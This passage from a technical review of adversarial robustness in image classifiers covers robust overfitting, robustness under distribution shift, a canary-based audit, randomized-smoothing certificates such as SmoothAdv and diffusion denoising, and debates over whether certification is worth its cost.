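| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 71.6% | 68.9% | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |

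Unlike the drops in robustness from larger budgets and other norms, this one occurs entirely within the threat model. Robust accuracy measured on test images already includes it, so it does not make published figures wrong. But anyone who judged the network by its training loss would think it was becoming more robust.

Stopping training early recovers nearly all of the lost robustness. The "best" column slightly overstates robustness because the stopping point was chosen using the test images. Rice and colleagues therefore set aside 1,000 training images for an 18-layer network and stopped when robustness on those images was highest. The network kept 53.1% accuracy under attack on the test set, compared with 53.3% at the best point in training.

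Early stopping also changes how we should judge the progress from new training methods. Much of TRADES's apparent advantage over ordinary adversarial training came from when training stopped. TRADES had reported 56.6% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, which looked like a large improvement. With the same architecture and attack, ordinary adversarial training reached 57.7% when Rice and colleagues stopped it at its best point, and TRADES fell to 49.4% when they let it run to the end.

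Of the other remedies tested, only extra unlabelled images clearly improved on early stopping. Their best result was 59.8% robust accuracy, which fits the large gains from extra data on the leaderboards. Penalising large weights left the 18-layer network with at most 47.0% at the end of training, and hiding patches of the training images or blending pairs of them left it with about 51%. Larger networks reached a higher peak, but their robust accuracy still fell afterwards.

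### Images from a different source

In practice, a network often has to classify images that differ from its training set in style, place or equipment. Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, trained 50-layer networks on several groups of images, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and tested them on a group not used in training, such as sketches. They used PGD for training and AutoAttack for testing, both with a budget of 2/255.

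The last column below divides accuracy under attack by accuracy on unaltered images, which gives the share of correct answers that survive the attack.

| Dataset | Familiar groups: unaltered, attacked | New group: unaltered, attacked | Correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (artistic styles) | 92.8%, 76.0% | 75.3%, 56.7% | 82% → 75% |
| OfficeHome (everyday objects) | 72.0%, 52.3% | 52.2%, 34.0% | 73% → 65% |
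| VLCS (photo collections) | 79.7%, 58.8% | 69.2%, 47.1% | 74% → 68% |
| TerraIncognita (wildlife cameras) | 71.6%, 52.9% | 27.5%, 4.0% | 74% → 14% |
| Camelyon17 (tissue from hospitals) | 95.3%, 83.3% | 91.4%, 61.0% | 87% → 67% |

Alhamoud and colleagues conclude that robustness carries over to unseen groups, and in the first three rows it mostly does. The networks there lose accuracy under attack mainly because they recognise fewer of the unaltered images. On the wildlife pictures, robustness hardly carries over at all. The hospital result is also less reassuring than it looks, because accuracy on unaltered slides fell by only 4 points while accuracy under attack fell by 22. Someone who tested only unaltered slides at the new hospital would miss the larger drop.

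For networks trained for randomised smoothing, the average certified radius of the smoothed classifiers fell by only about 6% on unseen groups in PACS, but the drop in certified robustness at the unseen hospital was about four times as large. A standard measure of how different the new images looked did not predict how much robustness would carry over.

Li and colleagues tested a wider range of changes, including alternative versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and noise. Average robust accuracy for the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ networks fell by 18 points overall, but by 30 under fog and 32 under altered contrast. One network lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9, so a good score on clean test images does not rule out a weakness to a particular corruption.

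They also found that the most robust networks lose the most percentage points of robust accuracy, and conclude that progress on the standard test brings diminishing returns elsewhere. That conclusion depends on measuring the loss in points. Averaged over changed images and unfamiliar attacks, the best network in their main comparison fell from 70.7% to 40.1% and the weakest from 43.3% to 25.0%. Both kept about 57% of their robust accuracy, so improvements on the standard test carried over roughly in proportion.

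Adversarial training may make a network worse at handling natural changes to images. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) compared 55 ImageNet networks and found that, among networks with the same architecture, there was a trade-off between resisting attacks and handling natural changes.

Training on one kind of change also has limits when no norm bounds the change. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned three networks on ImageNet pictures, half of which had a semi-transparent geometric pattern on top. This made the networks robust to new arrangements of the pattern but not to new colours. Six people who tried a ten-class version of the task stayed above 93% accuracy even with the most opaque pattern.

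### Deliberately mislabelled images

Jung and Szyller tried to find a network's weakest points by planting test cases, called canaries, in its training data. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the main version of their audit works as follows:

1. Train a reference network. For each training image, compute the correct class's lead m over the runner-up, and estimate the lowest lead an attacker could leave as m − ε‖∇m‖₁.
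2. Take the 1% of training images with the lowest estimates, which is 500 images, and change each label to the runner-up class. Leave the images themselves unchanged.
3. Adversarially train a new network on the altered data.
4. Keep the planted images to which the new network gives the false label.
5. Use 20-step PGD to push its answer back to the true class.

The new network learned the false label for 337 of the 500 images, and PGD reversed it for 307 of those (91.10%). PGD caused errors on 36.82% of the ordinary test images that the network classified correctly. Jung and Szyller take the gap as evidence that standard evaluations miss systematic weaknesses.

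The 91.10% is not an adversarial risk, though, because the planted images are not a random sample. The audit picks training images close to a boundary, mislabels them, and counts only those whose false label the network learned. The network already misclassifies these images before the attack, and a successful attack changes its prediction to the correct label.

The choice of weak points explains little of the gap. When Jung and Szyller planted randomly chosen images with the runner-up label, PGD reversed 85.07% of the false labels that the network learned. With random false labels, it reversed 80.00% of the only 15 that the network learned. PGD probably reverses so many because each planted image is surrounded by correctly labelled images of its true class, so the false label holds only in a small region around it. If so, the audit measures how firmly a network memorises wrong labels, which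 may have little to do with how it treats correct ones.

Its results for different training methods fit this explanation. A TRADES network learned 98% of the false labels and PGD reversed only 64.29% of them, so it looks much stronger in the audit. On ordinary images, however, PGD succeeded slightly more often against it (38.65%) than against the network with standard adversarial training. The audit figure also varies with the share of planted images, without a consistent trend. When that share rose from 1% to 2%, 3% and 5%, the figure for standard adversarial training went from 91.10% to 75.59%, 79.95% and 86.51%.

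The audit does not refute any claim about robust accuracy, and it found no violated certificates in the two certified defences it covered. Its motivation is still sound, because an attacker who can choose which image to alter will pick an easy one, and an average does not show how easy the easiest images are to attack. Attacking correctly labelled test images with equally low estimated leads would measure that weakness directly.

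## What does a certificate add, and what does it cost?

A certificate guarantees a minimum level of robustness that no future attack can lower. Smoothing can provide one for a large network, but only if researchers build the system for that purpose, and such systems make more mistakes. On CIFAR-10, a leading 2025 system classifies 75.2% of unaltered images correctly and certifies 62.8% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. The best adversarially trained network on RobustBench has no certificate, but its accuracy under attack at the same radius is 84.97%. Each smoothing certificate also takes thousands of runs of the network, while an ordinary prediction takes one.

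### SmoothAdv

Adversarial training usually attacks the base network f, but a smoothing certificate depends on f's predictions for noisy copies of an image. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) therefore introduces SmoothAdv, which attacks the smoothed classifier g and trains f on the resulting adversarial examples.

A vote count has no useful slope, because a tiny change to the image usually changes no votes. SmoothAdv replaces each vote with F(x)_y, the probability that the network gives to the correct class y, and averages it over the noise. The attack then looks for the perturbation δ that solves

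max { −log E[ F(x + δ + η)_y ] : ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε }, where η ~ N(0, σ²I)

Cohen and colleagues had earlier suggested averaging the loss itself, E[ −log F(x + δ + η)_y ], and found that the attack did not work well. The order of the logarithm and the average makes a large difference. Suppose a classifier with two classes sees a cat, and the attacker can choose between two perturbations:

| Perturbation | Probability of "cat" on noisy copies | −log of the average | Average of −log | Majority vote |
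|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 on every copy | 0.92 | 0.92 | dog |
| B | 0.999 on 60%, 0.001 on 40% | 0.51 | 2.76 | cat |

Only A changes the vote, and SmoothAdv scores it higher than B. Averaging the losses scores B higher, because confident errors have a very large loss even when most copies are still classified correctly.

Nobody can compute the average over all possible noise, so SmoothAdv estimates the gradient from m noise samples:

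gradient ≈ ∇( −log( (1/m) Σ F(x + δ + ηᵢ)_y ) )

For each image, training on CIFAR-10 works as follows:

1. Draw between one and eight noise samples.
2. Take two to ten PGD steps with this gradient, using the same noise samples at every step.
3. Add those noise samples to the perturbed image and train f on the resulting copies.

The attack plays no part in the certificate. After training, Salman and colleagues apply Cohen and colleagues' sampling procedure to f, so the certificates are valid even if the attack missed most errors during training. These are the certified accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

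| ℓ2 radius | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 61 | 43 | 22 | 13 | 10 | 4 |
| SmoothAdv | 73 | 58 | 38 | 29 | 24 | 16 |
| SmoothAdv with extra training data | 81 | 63 | 37 | 29 | 25 | 16 |

Each column uses whichever network did best at that radius, so no single network achieves a whole row. A radius of 1.75 just covers the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, so SmoothAdv certifies 24% of images at that budget. Nandy and colleagues certified about 3% with an ordinary adversarially trained network. But the SmoothAdv network that reaches 24% classifies only 53% of unaltered images correctly.

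Salman and colleagues also smoothed networks they had trained with ordinary PGD attacks on f. These networks had noticeably lower certified accuracy than SmoothAdv's at every radius, which is further evidence that training has to match the certification method.

Training against larger perturbations (a higher ε) increases robustness at large radii but reduces it at small ones. With σ = 0.25, raising ε from 0.25 to 2 increased certified accuracy at radius 0.75 from 37% to 46% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 82% to 61%.

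### Bounding the smoothed classifier from both sides

SmoothAdv also attacks the same classifier g that the certificate covers, so g's true robust accuracy is at least its certified accuracy and at most its accuracy under attack.

When Salman and colleagues attacked the networks of Cohen and colleagues, the accuracy that remained was lower than the certified accuracy of their own networks. That gives a chain of inequalities:

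true robust accuracy of SmoothAdv ≥ its certified accuracy > accuracy of Cohen's networks under attack ≥ their true robust accuracy

Apart from sampling error, this proves that SmoothAdv made the classifiers more robust, not just easier to certify or harder to attack. Attacks alone could not have proved it, because a better attack might change which of two uncertified networks looks more robust.

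The upper bound is useful only if the attack averages over many noise samples. With m = 1, the attack looks for a perturbation that fools the network on one noisy copy, and that perturbation may have little effect on the other votes. Salman and colleagues found that this was weaker than an ordinary PGD attack on f. The attack improved as they added samples, up to about 128. With 128 samples and 20 steps, it needs 2,560 forward and backward passes per image.

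They also tried a gradient estimate that needs no backward passes. It multiplies each noise sample by the probability F(x + δ + η)_y, divides by σ², and averages the results. The estimate is right on average but far too noisy. With σ = 0.25 and a probability near 1, each term has a length of about 222, while the true gradient's length is at most about 1.6. Averaging 128 terms still leaves an error of about 20.

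*Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same two-sided reasoning to distances and shows that access to a model's certificates can help an attacker find smaller perturbations.

### Certifying a system around a standard network

SmoothAdv requires training a new network. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) instead keep an existing classifier f and put a denoiser D in front of it. The system adds noise to the image, removes as much of the noise as possible, classifies the result, and repeats this to get a majority vote. They train D mainly to preserve the label f gives the clean image, which matters more here than restoring every pixel.

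On ImageNet, smoothing a standard network without a denoiser certified 4% of images at radius 0.5. Adding a denoiser raised this to 33%, or to 31% when the standard network's gradients were unavailable and the denoiser was trained on substitute classifiers. A network that Cohen and colleagues had trained on noisy images reached 52%.

Denoised smoothing cleans up images, as PixelDefend and other broken defences did. Those defences relied on removing the attacker's perturbation, but denoised smoothing only has to remove random noise, because the smoothing theorem bounds the effect of the attacker's perturbation. If the denoiser works badly, the certified radii shrink but the certificates remain valid.

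As with other smoothing certificates, the guarantee covers only the majority vote, which here is taken over f(D(x + η)). The predictions of f itself therefore have no certificate, even if f is adversarially trained.

In 2022 Carlini and colleagues replaced the custom denoiser with a diffusion model, which has already learned to remove Gaussian noise. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, describe how it works. At each stage of its training, a diffusion model sees images of the form √ᾱ·x + √(1 − ᾱ)·ε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise and ᾱ falls as the noise increases. To denoise an image with noise level σ, the system does the following:

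1. Find the stage at which √((1 − ᾱ)/ᾱ) is closest to σ. For σ = 0.5 on the model's own pixel scale, ᾱ is 0.8.
2. Multiply the noisy image by √ᾱ, so that it looks like an image from that stage.
3. Have the model estimate the noise, then subtract it in a single step.

Diffusion models normally remove noise over many steps, but doing so here would be slower and would let errors build up. If the model estimates the noise as ε̂, the denoised image is x + σ(ε − ε̂). The remaining error grows with σ, and the classifier receives images unlike those it trained on.

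Carlini and colleagues dealt with this by fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images. Hedayatnia and colleagues go further and use a PGD-like step to find noise that the denoiser and classifier handle especially badly, then train the classifier on the result. This is adversarial training again, but the attacker chooses the smoothing noise instead of a small perturbation. They compared the three versions, with certified accuracy in per cent:

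| Classifier after the diffusion denoiser | CIFAR-10, radius 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 1.0 | ImageNet, 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 45.2 | 23.0 | 62 | 54 | 30 |
| Fine-tuned on denoised images | 57.0 | 42.8 | 68 | 59 | 39 |
| Fine-tuned on worst-case noise | 62.8 | 46.6 | 74 | 64 | 40 |

The tests used only 500 images for CIFAR-10 and 100 for ImageNet, so the six-point gain on ImageNet at radius 0.5 amounts to six more images. On CIFAR-10, the result at radius 0.5 is no better than the 63% that SmoothAdv reached with extra data in 2019. The progress is clearer at radius 1.0, where SmoothAdv's best result was 40%.

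### Two results that need caution

Some papers from 2026 report larger certificates, but their figures are not comparable with these. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 76.1% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 radius of 3.0, against 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. Its method is also nearly ten times faster than sampling, but it treats the network as linear near each image and calculates the effect of the noise from that approximation. Cohen and colleagues' certificates need no such approximation, because their theorem holds for any network.

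*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes HyCAS, a defence that adds randomness inside the network as well as to the image. With σ = 0.25, the paper reports 8.52% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 2.0. Certifying that radius by sampling would take about ten quadrillion samples per image, so the result presumably depends on the paper's other argument, that HyCAS can at most double the distance between two inputs. Dhar, Xia and colleagues prove this for a single block and claim the same limit for a stack of blocks. That does not follow, because ten blocks that each double a distance multiply it by 1,024.

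### Lower accuracy on unaltered images

More noise allows larger certificates but makes images harder to recognise. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) measured this in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, using Carlini and colleagues' diffusion method on CIFAR-10. The last row shows their own method, which chooses the noise level σ separately for each image.

| Noise level | Unaltered images | Radius 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2.0 |
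|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 86.61% | 57.02% | 35.30% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.5 | 73.49% | 49.46% | 38.20% | 19.54% | 0% |
| σ = 1.0 | 47.98% | 32.17% | 25.16% | 14.49% | 4.89% |
| Chosen for each image, with fine-tuning | 70.53% | 45.27% | 34.15% | 17.84% | 6.65% |

Choosing σ for each image is unsafe if an attack can change the choice. The similar variant by Nandy and colleagues had this problem. Sun and colleagues solve it by using a second smoothed classifier to choose σ. If that classifier certifies its choice up to a radius of 0.8, and the main one certifies the label up to 1.1, the final answer cannot change within 0.8. Each certificate has a small probability of being wrong, so Sun and colleagues split the permitted error rate of 0.1% between the two.

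They conclude that their method performs well at both small and large radii, which no single noise level can do. In the table, however, a fixed σ of 0.5 does a few points better than their method on unaltered images and at every radius shown up to 1.25, even without fine-tuning. At radius 2.0, their method certifies some images and σ = 0.5 certifies none.

### Computing time

With 10,000 noise samples per image, Sun and colleagues needed 14.07 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image on a high-end consumer graphics card, or 22.58 seconds when they also chose σ. At 14.07 seconds per image, certifying the full test set of 10,000 images would take about 39 hours, or about 16 days with the 100,000 samples that Cohen and colleagues used. This is why many papers certify only a few hundred images. Even a prediction without a certificate needs around 100 runs of the network, because the smoothed classifier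 returns the network's most common answer across noisy copies of the image.

Using 10,000 samples instead of 100,000 saves time but lowers the largest possible radius from 3.8σ to 3.2σ.

*LipNeXt* (2026), which develops a method with deterministic certificates, objects that a smoothing certificate can be wrong. Researchers usually keep the error rate below 0.1%, but the paper argues that this is too high for security-critical uses and that lowering it would require far more samples. When all the noisy copies agree, though, doubling the number of samples reduces the permitted error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million, with no loss of radius. The thousands of runs that smoothing already needs for each image are a more serious problem.

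### Resistance to ℓ∞ attacks

Smoothing certifies ℓ2 robustness, while most adversarially trained networks are trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. On ImageNet, Hedayatnia and colleagues certify 56% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.5. That radius guarantees ℓ∞ robustness only up to just under 1/255, about a quarter of the usual perturbation limit.

A smoothed classifier may resist ℓ∞ attacks well beyond what its certificate guarantees, so a fair comparison has to attack both smoothed and adversarially trained networks. Dhar and colleagues did this on four sets of medical images, using AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. The two smoothing methods are Adaptive Randomized Smoothing (ARS) and Dual Randomized Smoothing (DRS), a 2024 method unrelated to the one by Sun and colleagues. Each cell gives accuracy on unaltered images, then accuracy under attack.

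| Images | Adversarial training | ARS | DRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 89.1%, 74.2% | 84.8%, 72.8% | 83.9%, 71.6% |
| Colorectal tissue | 92.2%, 76.3% | 86.8%, 74.6% | 85.9%, 73.5% |
| Skin lesions | 75.2%, 54.2% | 69.8%, 52.7% | 68.9%, 51.6% |
| Retinas | 78.2%, 58.3% | 72.9%, 57.6% | 71.9%, 56.5% |

Adversarial training scores higher in every comparison, but only by 0.7 to 2.8 points under attack. Results varied by about three or four points between training runs, so none of these gaps is convincing alone. The lead on unaltered images is larger, at 4.3 to 6.3 points.

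The true gap under attack may be wider than the table suggests. SmoothAdv showed that a smoothed classifier is hard to attack without averaging over many noise samples, and a standard AutoAttack run may average over too few. The same concern applies to HyCAS, which has the best scores in the comparison. Its score on chest X-rays falls only from 89.5% to 86.9% under attack. Dhar and colleagues explain its success on CIFAR by saying that fresh randomness helps to "thwart extended optimization", but unusable gradients can also thwart optimization and make a defence look robust when it isn't.

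They also plot HyCAS's certified ℓ2 accuracy together with its accuracy under ℓ∞ attack, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The plot matches larger certified radii with larger attack budgets, so both accuracies would fall for any network. They describe this as a trade-off in which robustness to attack shrinks as the certified radius grows. But raising σ from 0.25 to 0.5 reportedly improved both accuracies at large perturbations, whereas under a trade-off one would have fallen. Ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 did fall, from 85.4% to 80.7%.

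### Is a certificate worth having?

Mangal and colleagues argue that certification ends a cat-and-mouse game in which every defence lasts only until someone finds a better attack, because certified accuracy also holds against attacks that nobody has invented. (Their proof assumes that images with different correct labels are at least twice the budget apart.)

The possibility of better attacks is not enough to make the certified system the better choice. Hedayatnia and colleagues' system has a certified accuracy of 62.8% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and an accuracy of 75.2% on unaltered images, so its robust accuracy at that budget must be between the two. The best adversarially trained network currently has 84.97% accuracy under attack. A new attack would have to lower that figure by about 10 points before the certified system could be ahead, and by about 22 points before it was certain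 to be. Better attacks have usually lowered the accuracy of ordinary adversarially trained networks by only a few points. The certificate therefore protects users if today's attacks miss an unusually large number of errors, but users lose accuracy immediately.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) object in *Position* that a certificate doesn't prove that the answer is right or that nobody altered the input before it arrived, so an adversarial example can have one too. They point out that a classifier that always gives the same answer would receive a certificate for every image. They warn that certificates may amount to "security theater", because users who hear the word "guarantee" will expect more protection than they get.

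Something like their example has happened in practice. A few SmoothAdv training runs produced networks with about 10% accuracy both on unaltered images and at every certified radius, as we would expect from a network that always gives the same answer. These networks did not look robust, because certified accuracy includes only correct answers.

Mangal and colleagues had already answered the point about altered inputs with a proof. Suppose the attacker can move an image by at most 0.5, and the classifier labels the input it receives "dog" with a certified radius of 0.5. The original image must lie within that radius, so the classifier would have labelled it "dog" as well. If the image shows a cat, the attack did not cause the error. If the certified radius were only 0.3, the original image might lie outside it, and the attack could have changed the label.

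Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction cannot change if the attacker stays within the certified budget. The dispute is about whether real attackers will stay within it. Outside a benchmark, no rule stops an attacker from leaving the certified region by rotating a picture or making a larger change that people still overlook. Robust accuracy measured with PGD also covers only attacks within a set budget, so this limit is not a reason to prefer an uncertified network.

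Using the reply in practice also means certifying every input as it arrives, which Mangal and colleagues consider too slow with smoothing. They recommend networks with a known Lipschitz constant, which can be certified almost instantly. A system that rejects uncertified inputs would also reject some correct answers. At radius 0.5, Hedayatnia and colleagues' system would reject about 12% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images that it classifies correctly, and an attacker could deliberately cause more rejections.

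In their earlier paper, Cullen and colleagues recommend keeping certificates secret because an attacker can use them as a guide. Secrecy would achieve little under the usual threat model, where the attacker knows the network's weights and the noise level and so can compute the certificates. It could still help against an attacker who can only send images and read the answers.
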